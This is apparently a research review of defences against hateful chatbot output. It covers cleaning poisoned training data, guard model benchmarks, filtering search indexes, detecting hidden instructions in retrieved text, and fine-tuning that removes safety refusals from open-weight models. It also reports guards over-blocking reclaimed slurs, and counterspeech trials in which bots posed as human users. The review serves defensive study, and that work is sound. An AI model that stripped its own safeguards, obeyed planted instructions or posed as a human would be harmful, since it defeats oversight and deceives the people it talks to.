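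Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, tested a defence for chatbots whose training data contains toxic exchanges. In one experiment they mixed 12,000 offensive exchanges, including insults, threats and hate speech, into a training set of 40,000. In another, 2,200 of 22,000 exchanges had subtler faults: the reply agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a biased opinion or ignored signs of distress. They trained three chatbots on this data, the largest a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

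Optimus works in four steps:

1. A safety-trained language model reads each exchange and answers whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. If "no" gets a probability of at least 0.5, the program flags the exchange.
2. The program replaces each flagged reply with either a stock apology or a polite new reply that suits the conversation.
3. The developer trains the chatbot on the repaired data.
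4. The developer trains it again on pairs of replies, so that it comes to prefer each replacement to the toxic original.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a message x, a replacement h and a toxic reply t, it adjusts the chatbot π to increase

log σ(β log[π(h|x) / π₀(h|x)] − β log[π(t|x) / π₀(t|x)]),

where π₀ is the chatbot as it was before this step, σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the chatbot may drift from π₀. At the start both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5. The value rises as the replacement becomes more probable and the toxic reply less so.

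The table shows how often the LLaMA-2 chatbot gave a toxic reply to a toxic message, using replacements written to suit the conversation.

| Training | Offensive exchanges | Subtler faults |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data only | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged exchanges deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Flagged replies replaced, then DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% |

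Deleting the flagged exchanges failed because the chatbot still learned from toxic exchanges the classifier had missed. Replacing the flagged exchanges worked better because the chatbot also learned how to answer toxic messages. Once the replacements were ready, the full procedure took 2.49 hours of computing, compared with 1.22 hours for ordinary training. It also made the chatbot about 17% worse at predicting real replies in the offensive test, as measured by perplexity, though its answers fitted the conversation slightly better.

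Cheruvu and colleagues say that Optimus works even with a classifier that misses 85% of one kind of toxicity. This was true for biased opinions and ignored distress, but not for agreement with toxic remarks, the largest category. When the classifier missed 85% of these agreements, the chatbot still gave toxic replies 46% of the time. Agreement is also the fault most relevant to hateful replies, since a chatbot can endorse a bigoted post without using a hateful word.

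The classifier that scored the chatbots' replies detected only about 60% of toxic ones, so all the true rates are probably higher. Optimus held up well against several attacks. Under the most successful, which corrupted the replacement replies, the toxicity rate was 17.3%, compared with 50.1% without Optimus. In a separate test on a small chatbot that kept learning from its users after release, as people often imagine Tay did, Optimus cut the share of toxic messages that received toxic replies from 54.8% to 0.6%.

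All of this assumes that the developer wants a polite chatbot. Optimus does not stop someone from training a model on abusive text to make it abusive.

### Guard models on requests and answers

A guard model can block an exchange even if the main model might comply. Some guards also name the category of harm, such as hate. Developers now train guards on much more data. *TRACE* (2026) reports training sets ranging from about 14,000 examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023 to 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026. Some recent guards, including XGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also accept categories that the operator defines.

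The most useful independent comparison is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 24 guards and general language models on 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The table shows four of the 24 systems.

| System | Harmful requests caught | Hate speech caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 85.0% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
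| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 64.4% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 71.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 0.29 |

All four guards did worse on hate speech than overall. One likely reason is that most of the hate speech entries were statements, not requests. A guard designed to detect requests for harmful help may not flag a bigoted opinion. There were only 100 hate speech entries, so each hate speech figure could be off by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the gap between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 is too large to be due to chance.

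Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Qwen3Guard can check a million requests for about $4 when it processes many at once, while GPT-5.2 would cost nearly $500. The setting matters more, because Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests but only 82.3% on its loose setting, which lets "controversial" requests through.

The low false-alarm rates are less reassuring than they look because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests. They also tested specialised detectors on jailbreaks, but the jailbreak prompts they built themselves did not include hate speech. In the jailbreak tests, the typical specialised detector flagged half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the typical general model.

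There is much less evidence on how well guards that check answers detect hate. Waibl and colleagues excluded hate speech from that test because models tended to answer hateful statements by affirming them, which adds no new harmful information. That is sensible for a test of dangerous instructions, but a guard against hateful replies needs to catch answers that affirm bigoted posts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard developer's own paper, gives average F1 scores on answers of 83.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 80.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but these cover harm in general. Even separate scores for hate would be hard to compare, because guards define their categories differently. In the comparison of commercial guards in *LionGuard 2* (2025), Microsoft's "hate" category includes insults, while OpenAI has a separate category for harassment.

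Adding a guard to a safety-trained model also helps less than the guard's own score suggests, because both tend to catch the same requests. In one part of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a model refused 307 requests and answered 340. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests the model refused but only 4% of those it answered. If the guard had flagged both groups at the same rate, about 14%, it would have stopped roughly 49 of the 340 answered requests instead of about 14. An operator should therefore test a guard on the requests that its model answers.

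### Search indexes and retrieved text

The operator of a chatbot that searches for material before answering can add safeguards at two more points, by cleaning the index in advance or by checking search results before the model reads them. Safety training does not replace these safeguards. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that it carried over poorly to retrievers, though they measured the danger and did not test a defence.

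The simplest way to clean an index is to run a guard over every passage and delete those it flags. At Qwen3Guard's price for short requests, 10 million passages would cost about $40, and somewhat more if they were long. A milder option is to lower a hateful passage's position in the results:

new score = similarity − λ × hate score

Suppose a hateful passage has a similarity of 0.90 and a hate score of 0.8, while a harmless one has 0.84 and 0.1. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, their new scores are 0.82 and 0.83, so the harmless passage ranks first. With λ = 0.05, the scores are 0.86 and 0.835, and the hateful passage still ranks first. Down-ranking keeps hateful material available to a historian who searches for it by name, but it doesn't protect users when every close match is hateful.

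Small error rates matter more when a model reads several passages at once. If a search returns ten hateful passages and a guard catches each with probability 0.85, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80,

assuming that the guard's mistakes are independent. A check on the finished answer is therefore still necessary, however clean the index looks.

Unlike cleaning the index, checking passages at the moment of use lets the guard assess them together with the user's post, so it can catch a sentence that is harmless by itself but hateful as a reply. Ten checks in a row would add about two seconds, or much less if they run at the same time. For a bot that only retrieves its replies, this check is also the last one before publication.

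Retrieved text can also contain hidden instructions to the model, which dedicated detectors are good at finding. PIGuard, which had the best balance in Waibl and colleagues' tests, caught 92.1% of such attempts and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. It would not help with an ordinary hateful post, which can influence the model's answer without giving any instructions.

### Why open weights weaken these safeguards

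The safeguards described so far depend on the person who runs the system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the guard, search any collection they like and train the model to stop refusing.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how well safety training survives later changes to a model. They altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and convincing answer. An alteration counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached at least 0.74. Size did not protect the models, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after training on a few dozen examples. Even training on harmless data made the models somewhat more likely to comply with harmful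 requests.

Several teams have tried to build models that resist this. Five of the 21 models had such protection, and Hossain and colleagues also applied seven protective methods. The best known, TAR, lowered one Llama model's worst score by 0.12, but the protected model's knowledge score was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Most of the other methods made almost no difference. After tuning, a method called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, so the protection may stop careless or half-hearted attempts.

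These tests covered harmful requests in general. Hate is probably harder to protect against, because an altered model that has lost much of its knowledge can still write insults, even though it would give poor instructions for making a weapon.

The same problem limits the most promising alternative, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material on hazardous biology out of the training data, and its models appeared to withstand more hostile retraining than earlier studies had tried. A model can't easily recover technical facts it never learned. But hateful writing requires few facts, and a model needs little more than ordinary language and a handful of examples to produce it.

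### Controls on the platform

When someone runs their own model, only the platform can still act against them. The platform has less information about how the text was made but more about the account. The evidence for platform controls is weaker than the evidence for guards because it comes mostly from past incidents.

A limit on posting rate reduces the main advantage of automation, which is volume. GPT-4chan's bots wrote 15,000 posts in a day on a site that required no accounts. With a limit of 50 posts per account per day, the same output would take 300 accounts, which the operator would have to create and keep from being noticed. The limit costs the platform almost nothing, but it also restricts news services, transport alerts and people who happen to post a lot that day. A platform can reduce this problem by setting a stricter limit for new accounts or for replies to strangers. Rate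 limits do not stop an operator who sends one person three insults a day.

Labels for automated accounts help readers judge what they are reading and let them block bots as a group. Labelling works for companies that want to follow the rules but does little against covert bots, because classifiers for machine-written replies make too many mistakes for a platform to rely on them alone when labelling accounts.

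For a platform's own chatbot, the most useful control may be a review of changes to its instructions. A review might have caught the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's hateful replies of July 2025. A developer can run the old and new instructions on the same set of hostile threads and compare the answers before release. If a change makes 1% of replies hateful, the chance of seeing at least one in n trials is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 trials. For a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. Both numbers are manageable for a company whose chatbot answers hundreds of thousands of posts, although the test can only find faults that its threads provoke. Releasing the change to a small share of users first would limit the damage from faults the test misses.

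Logging makes the cause of a hateful reply easier to find, though it doesn't prevent the reply. A useful record contains the thread, any retrieved passages, the versions of the model and its instructions, the guard's scores and the final answer. With these, an investigator can tell whether a user provoked the reply, a search supplied it or an update caused it. If the operator keeps a record of deleted replies, it can also calculate how often hateful ones occur, which outsiders can't do from what remains online. Logging also reduces privacy because the record includes the words of people who did nothing wrong, so operators need to limit who can access it and how long they keep it.

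### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. They must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires them to respond to the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A platform would seem to need such an assessment before adding a chatbot to public threads, and may need another before making a major change to the chatbot's behaviour. The Act does not define illegal hate speech, which depends on other EU law and on national law.

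The EU's AI Act deals more with transparency than with content. Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with the marking duty. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. The marking duty probably doesn't cover a bot that reposts human replies, since its text is not synthetic.

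Hate is also not a priority in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Waibl and colleagues, the code lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and services that host users' posts to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that amounts to the offence of stirring up racial hatred. A bot can count as a user under the Act if it interacts with users' posts and the service does not control it. This definition suits an outsider's hateful bot better than a platform's own chatbot. A private chatbot that neither searches the web nor shares content between users may fall outside these duties. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

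American law gives the state far less power over such replies. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Matal v. Tam* (2017), but not true threats or incitement to imminent violence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from being treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". A platform can rely on this when a stranger's bot posts abuse. Its position is weaker when its own model writes the text, because the law counts anyone responsible, even in part, for creating information as a content provider. Since 2019, California has required bots to identify themselves, but only when they mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote.

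### The over-blocking objection

Every safeguard that blocks hate will also block some speech about hate. A journalist may ask for a summary of an extremist's speech, a historian may quote propaganda, and a member of a minority may use a reclaimed slur, one that the group has adopted for itself. Critics argue that filters harm these people even though determined abusers can avoid the filters.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and guard models, along with Perspective, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the groups targeted by the slurs had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. Labeling every post as reclaimed would therefore have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both with extra definitions in their prompts. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.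 The systems' labels matched community members' judgments least often for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

WildGuard flagged only 0.3% of the harmless requests in the tests by Waibl and colleagues. Both results can be right, because those requests had nothing to do with hate. A low average rate of false alarms is therefore very weak evidence of how a guard treats the people who most often discuss hate or use reclaimed words.

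The test is somewhat harsh, though. The human judges had to assume that each author belonged to the group, which a program can't determine from a single post. WildGuard was also designed for chatbot requests, not social media posts.

Refusals by language models are harder to interpret. In the tests by Becker and colleagues, GPT-5-nano refused 1,521 of 1,836 requests. Only 918 of the requests were negative, so it must have refused at least 603 of the 918 positive or neutral ones, or 66%. However, 612 of the positive or neutral requests came inside a jailbreak. The model may have refused nearly all of these because of the jailbreak and answered almost every plain one. The published totals are therefore not enough to tell whether it severely over-blocks harmless requests.

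Chance and Chang tested whether a clearer policy can correct these mistakes by adding a sentence to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its average estimate of a violation fell for derogatory uses (by 0.06) as well as reclaimed ones (by 0.13). They conclude that the model had not learned to tell the two apart, and they found that definitions made two other models worse. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not take such instructions in the test, so an operator who finds this fault in them has no quick way to fix it.

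A better reply is that blocking does not always cost the same. If a chatbot declines to write something, the user can rephrase the request or write it without help. If a platform deletes a person's post, it silences that person. Let B be the harm of blocking a legitimate text, H the harm of letting a hateful one through and p the probability that the text is hateful. Blocking does less expected harm when

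p > B / (B + H).

If wrongly blocking a chatbot's answer does a quarter as much harm as a hateful reply, the operator should block answers whose probability of being hateful is above 0.2. If wrongly deleting a person's post does four times as much harm as leaving a hateful one up, the threshold is 0.8. A platform could therefore reasonably use a strict guard on its own chatbot's answers and a lenient one on its users' posts.

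This does not fully answer the critics, because someone still has to choose B and H, and the people a filter silences will put a higher value on B than its operator does. The Digital Services Act gives them some protection. Platforms must explain why they remove a post, and all but the smallest must handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automation alone. These rights apply to users whose posts a platform restricts, so they offer little to a scholar whose question a chatbot has declined to answer.

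## Field trials of automated counterspeech

A platform that deletes hateful posts will also delete some innocent ones. Counterspeech avoids this problem by answering hateful posts instead of removing them, but few people are willing to do it. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only a quarter of the Germans who saw hate speech online intervened. A program doesn't get tired or frightened, and the retrieval and generation methods that can produce hateful replies can also produce answers to them. Several teams have tested automated counterspeech on real users, with mixed results.

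### From imitating people to predicting the outcome

Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, introduced the task of generating counterspeech. They collected 5,020 conversations from Reddit and 11,825 from Gab, and asked crowdworkers to mark the hateful posts and write a short reply that might curb the hate. The workers wrote more than 41,000 replies. In many, they pointed out the offensive word or called the post racist or sexist. In others, they expressed some sympathy before objecting, or suggested that the poster read up on the subject. The researchers then trained a model to maximise the sum of log p(r | c) over all the examples, where c is a conversation and r is a worker's reply to it.

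This formula rewards replies for resembling the workers', whether or not they would calm anyone. It also favours stock phrases, such as asking someone to mind their language, because they fit almost any hateful post.

Zhu and Bhat (2021), in *Generate, Prune, Select*, used three steps to avoid the stock phrases. A generator produced 30,000 to 40,000 candidate replies without using any particular post as input. A grammar checker discarded 36% to 49% of them. The program then chose the remaining candidate that most closely matched the hateful post, much as the ranking step in the 2019 thesis did.

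Plain cosine similarity would favour replies that resemble the hateful post, so Zhu and Bhat first moved each reply's embedding e to a new position:

e′ = (W + BI)e

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding unchanged. The program learns W and B from real pairs of posts and replies, so that good replies end up near the posts they answer. Human judges compared the pipeline with three other systems and found its replies the most varied on all three datasets. They also found its replies the most relevant, though on Gab posts its lead over the next best system was small (0.47 against 0.42).

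*Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, by Yu, Blanco and Hong (2024), shifted attention to what happens after a reply. It scores the conversation that follows as

S = αU − (1 − α)C.

U is the sum of the square roots of the number of uncivil comments each person wrote. C is the same sum for civil comments, and α is 0.8, so incivility counts for more. If nobody writes a civil comment, five uncivil comments from one person give a U of √5 ≈ 2.24 and an S of about 1.8, while one each from five people gives a U of 5 and an S of 4. On Reddit, replies that led to high scores tended to be longer and to contain more negative words, and some were well-meant counterspeech.

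In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) used this score to steer a small Llama 2 model. They trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would lead to low, medium or high incivility. It predicted low incivility for 23% of the model's ordinary replies and for 54% when the prompt asked for a civil outcome. Reinforcement learning, with the classifier's prediction as the reward, raised this to 77%. Generating ten replies and keeping the one the classifier rated best raised it to 86%.

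The last two figures are partly circular, because the same classifier helped to produce the replies and then scored them. Two human raters disagreed with its ranking. They judged 54% of the best-of-ten replies likely to be effective, compared with 80% of the replies from a model that had simply learned from expert-written examples. The classifier had scored that model's replies at 23%. Hong and colleagues did not post any of the replies, because they thought doing so would be difficult and arguably unethical.

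### The trial on tweets about Ukrainian refugees

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, did post theirs. From 24 August to 19 September 2023, their program searched four times a day for recent Polish tweets about Ukrainian refugees and handled them as follows:

1. A classifier trained on 632 labelled tweets used each tweet's embedding to decide whether it was harmful.
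2. The program assigned each harmful tweet at random to receive a reply or not.
3. For a tweet due a reply, it compared the tweet's embedding with those of 23 verified articles, on subjects such as benefits and taxes, and picked the three most similar.
4. GPT-4 received the three articles and two examples of good replies, and wrote an answer of up to 200 characters.
5. A person had 45 minutes to approve or reject the answer.

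Each draft used about 1,600 tokens and cost $0.048 at $30 per million tokens. The same draft would have cost $0.008 with GPT-4o, a later model.

The program retrieved 61,507 tweets and flagged 3,143 as harmful. After human checks, the trial had 753 tweets with replies and 729 without. Podolak and colleagues measured engagement over about six days as

E = new likes / new impressions,

where an impression is one showing of the tweet to a user. They also counted new replies from other users, leaving out the bot's own.

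| Harmful tweets | Likes per 100 impressions, no bot reply | Likes per 100 impressions, bot reply | Change in likes per impression | p-value | Change in other users' replies per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets, at least 10 new impressions | 3.46 | 2.66 | −23% | 0.027 | +158% |
| Original tweets, at least 100 | 3.65 | 3.37 | −8% | 0.279 | +28% |
| Replies to other tweets, at least 10 | 3.31 | 3.62 | +8% | 0.775 | +387% |
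| Replies to other tweets, at least 100 | 3.79 | 3.19 | −16% | 0.148 | +40% |

Only the 23% drop in the first row is statistically significant, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The p-values appear to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall in engagement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% fall to no change. Making four comparisons also raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

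Podolak and colleagues also report a bootstrapped p-value of 0.003 for the same result, but they resampled only the tweets without replies and treated the other group's average as exact. If the two groups were equally noisy, this mistake would inflate the test statistic by a factor of √2, from about 1.93 to 2.73, which would account for the drop in the p-value from 0.027 to 0.003.

The two groups may not have been comparable either. Reviewers removed harmless tweets from both, but they also dropped 168 harmful tweets from the reply group because GPT-4's draft was poor. That was 16% of the harmful tweets with a draft, and many of the off-topic drafts answered tweets with pictures, videos or links. The published counts leave another 123 drafts unexplained. The top quarter of original tweets without replies each gained at least 1,701 impressions, compared with at least 606 for the top quarter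 of those with replies. Replies from an account with no followers could hardly have reduced the reach of popular tweets that much, so the control group probably had more popular tweets to begin with.

The rise in other users' replies is stronger evidence that the bot had an effect. Podolak and colleagues did not check whether these replies were hateful, so the rise could reflect support for the refugees or new arguments between users.

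### When tailored replies did worse than stock ones

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) criticised the Ukrainian trial for measuring likes, which show how an audience reacts but not whether the person posting hate stops. They ran their own trial on Twitter with 2,664 users who had posted hate, randomly assigning each to one of five groups. One group received no reply, two received stock messages, and two received replies that Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, had written for the particular post. In each pair, one group received an appeal to empathy and the other a warning that hateful posts can damage a person's reputation.

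Bär and colleagues then followed the users for two weeks, checking whether they deleted the hateful post, how many more hateful posts they wrote and whether their language became less toxic. The stock warning significantly reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not and may have made it worse.

This is the most direct evidence against machine-written counterspeech, but people wrote the stock messages and a model wrote the tailored ones, so the result could reflect either the tailoring or the model's style. Adding tailored replies by people and stock replies by a model would separate the two effects. Newer models may also do better than Llama 3.

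Tailored replies do better in studies that ask onlookers for their opinion. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024) generated replies to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit, using information about the community, the conversation and the user. In a preregistered experiment, crowdworkers rated some of these replies above generic ones. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* extends this approach. Both findings can be true, because a reply that takes up someone's argument may impress bystanders but also give that person more to dispute than a stock warning would.

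Field trials also give conflicting results about what a reply should say. *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025) reviews an experiment in which empathy was the only approach that consistently reduced hateful behaviour. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) tried four approaches on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets and had success when they asked senders to take the minority's perspective. Bär and colleagues, by contrast, got their clear result from warnings.

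### Stock replies to insults on Reddit

Stock replies do not always work. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran from November 2019 to April 2020. A program looked for personal insults, including hateful ones, and answered some of the people who posted them with one of 35 prepared messages. The messages followed seven strategies, such as apologising for the tense mood, appreciating the person's passion, scolding or posting a joke image. The team then compared the recipients' behaviour over the next week with that of people who had received no answer.

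In the paper's detailed results, people who received an automated reply posted an average of about 1.22 insults in the following week, compared with 1.14 for people who received no reply. All seven reply strategies had a higher average than no reply. These results are much less encouraging than the abstract, which says that automated replies can effectively reduce insults and that appreciation performed best.

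The team's statistical model does find a benefit for habitual insulters. If insults made up p% of someone's comments in the previous month, the model multiplies the expected number of insults after a bot's reply by

1.064 × 0.987ᵖ.

For someone with p = 20, this is about 0.82, or 18% fewer insults. The break-even point is a little under 5%, and below it the model predicts slightly more insults than with no reply. Appreciation has a similar break-even point but larger effects in both directions. For people who had posted no insults in the previous month, the model predicts 32% more insults with appreciation than with no reply. It would therefore be better to reply only to habitual insulters, though the share of their comments that were insults did not fall.

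The detector may have weakened the experiment, because some of the people the bot told to calm down may not have insulted anyone. Its machine-learning part had a precision of 0.88 on a test set in which half the comments were insults, but would be much less precise on ordinary comments, where insults are rarer. The detector also required an insulting word connected to "you", which must have removed many of the mistakes, but Hemphill and colleagues do not give the combined precision.

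The effect of a single reply may also be too small for trials of this size to measure. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, randomised 73,136 users in Nigeria who had engaged with hate speech. For 20 weeks, the treatment group received videos in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged tolerance. Hateful content fell by 2.5% to 5.5%, and about three-quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. One message from a stranger is unlikely to do more than 20 weeks of celebrity videos. Podolak and colleagues would have needed about 22 times as many tweets to measure a 5% effect to within 5 percentage points.

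### What counterspeech gets in return

People often argue with counterspeech. Albanyan, Hassan and Blanco (2023), in *Not All Counterhate Tweets Elicit the Same Replies*, labelled 2,621 replies to tweets that had countered hate. Of these, 51% disagreed with the counterspeech and the rest agreed. Of the replies that disagreed, 40% supported the hateful tweet and 24% attacked the person who had objected to it.

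Real support was probably lower than 49%, because the labellers counted any reply that didn't oppose the counterspeech as agreeing with it. The figures also leave out counterspeech that nobody answered and include no comparison with hateful tweets that went unchallenged. They show that hostile answers are common, but not that counterspeech increases the total amount of hate.

A person who objects to hate thus risks being harmed by abusive replies. If a program responds instead, the abuse can be directed at the program. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people made in their own words with 50 in which they quoted Grok or asked it to judge the claim. The false claims concerned elections, vaccines, climate change, mass shootings, and immigration and crime. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 corrections in people's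 own words had drawn at least one personal attack on their author, while none of the Grok corrections had.

With no attacks in 50 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, but that is far below 72%. A bigger problem is that the two groups may not be comparable. Asking Grok whether something is true is milder than telling a stranger they are wrong, and people who ask Grok may be less combative. Caramancion also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Grok normally answers when tagged, so its answer alone could meet this requirement, while an ordinary correction usually needed a reply from a person. Some of the anger may also have been directed at Grok's answer instead of the user's post.

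Caramancion claims only an association, and the study is about misinformation. Still, the result fits the finding in *@GrokSet* that people reply less to Grok than to each other. Fewer attacks may mean only that people ignore a chatbot, not that they changed their minds.

Longer conversations may be better at changing minds. JTA (2025) reports on a study in which researchers affiliated with the ADL invited people who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory to talk with a chatbot trained to counter such theories. Afterwards, the participants believed the theories less and viewed Jews more favourably. But they had agreed to the conversation, unlike people who receive uninvited public replies.

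### Telling people that it is a bot

The bot in the Ukrainian trial was identified as a bot in its profile, but readers of a thread could see its replies without opening the profile. GPT-4 was also instructed that it was a Polish Twitter user in their twenties, not a language model. Bär and colleagues used accounts with ordinary English names that posted about things like sunsets. To make its accounts look like those of normal Reddit users, Hemphill's team posted harmless comments from them.

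The argument for this concealment is that a rebuke may carry more weight if it seems to come from another member of the community. Bär and colleagues suggest that people who notice they are talking to a language model may resist its message or feel deceived. This risk is also an argument for disclosure, since a hidden bot does more damage if people discover it, which they may well do. In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024) found that both people and classifiers could easily distinguish Llama 2's counterspeech from human replies.

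None of these trials randomised whether accounts disclosed that they were automated. A team could test the effect of disclosure by sending the same reply from similar accounts and visibly labelling half of them as bots. In the European Union, the AI Act's transparency rules now make an unlabelled conversational bot hard to justify in any case.

### Human review and its cost

Reviewers in the Ukrainian trial rejected 406 of 1,282 drafts, or 32%. Of these, 238 answered tweets that were not hateful. The classifier had not labelled any non-hateful tweet as hateful in its original test, but during the trial a dispute over grain imports led to many angry tweets that were complaints, not hate. Another 91 drafts were of low quality, 43 were off-topic, 16 contained false or unverified statements, 15 cited an article that did not support them and 3 were inappropriate. Some of the false statements were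 attempts to correct remarks about Ukrainians that were slightly critical but true.

Without review, nearly one in three replies would have gone to the wrong person or said the wrong thing. But if a check takes one minute and the reviewer earns $15 an hour, review costs $0.25 per draft, about five times GPT-4's fee. With 1.7 drafts for every reply posted, generation and review together cost roughly $0.51 per reply, and cheaper models barely reduce that.

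Stock replies take less work to review than generated ones, because a person can approve a set of 35 messages once and the program can't add invented facts to them. The program can still send them to the wrong people, so someone would have to check what the detector flags, as Bär and colleagues did by hand.

Another option is for the program to draft a reply that a person edits and posts under their own name. This avoids undisclosed bots and means that a person reviews every reply, but far fewer replies can be posted, and the person is again exposed to abuse. Obermaier and colleagues also doubt that many people who don't already speak up would use such a tool.

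### Are generic replies a problem?

Critics often call automated counterspeech bland. Song and colleagues found that Llama 2's replies were more polite than human ones and less specific to the post. One remedy is to add retrieved facts, and in the Ukrainian trial, 398 of the 753 replies linked to a source. On original tweets, replies with links drew more discussion than those without, but the hateful tweets received about the same number of likes in both cases.

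In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) tried to make replies address the belief behind a hateful post. They gave small language models the stereotype underlying each of 496 posts in English, Spanish and Italian. They also specified what kind of trait the stereotype attributed to the group, and whether that trait was supposedly common to most members or part of their nature. The replies became more specific, more factual and better argued in all three languages, even when the post only implied the stereotype.

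Those scores came from human raters and three language models, two of them from the same families as the models that wrote the replies. In the field trial that compared tailored and generic replies, a generic warning worked better on the people posting hate, so blandness may matter less to them than to raters. The case for specific replies is stronger when they are meant for everyone else in the thread, but Bär and colleagues measured only the behaviour of the person who wrote the hateful post. Hemphill's team recorded how other Reddit users voted on the bots' messages, and the response was generally positive, but the bots sent only stock messages.
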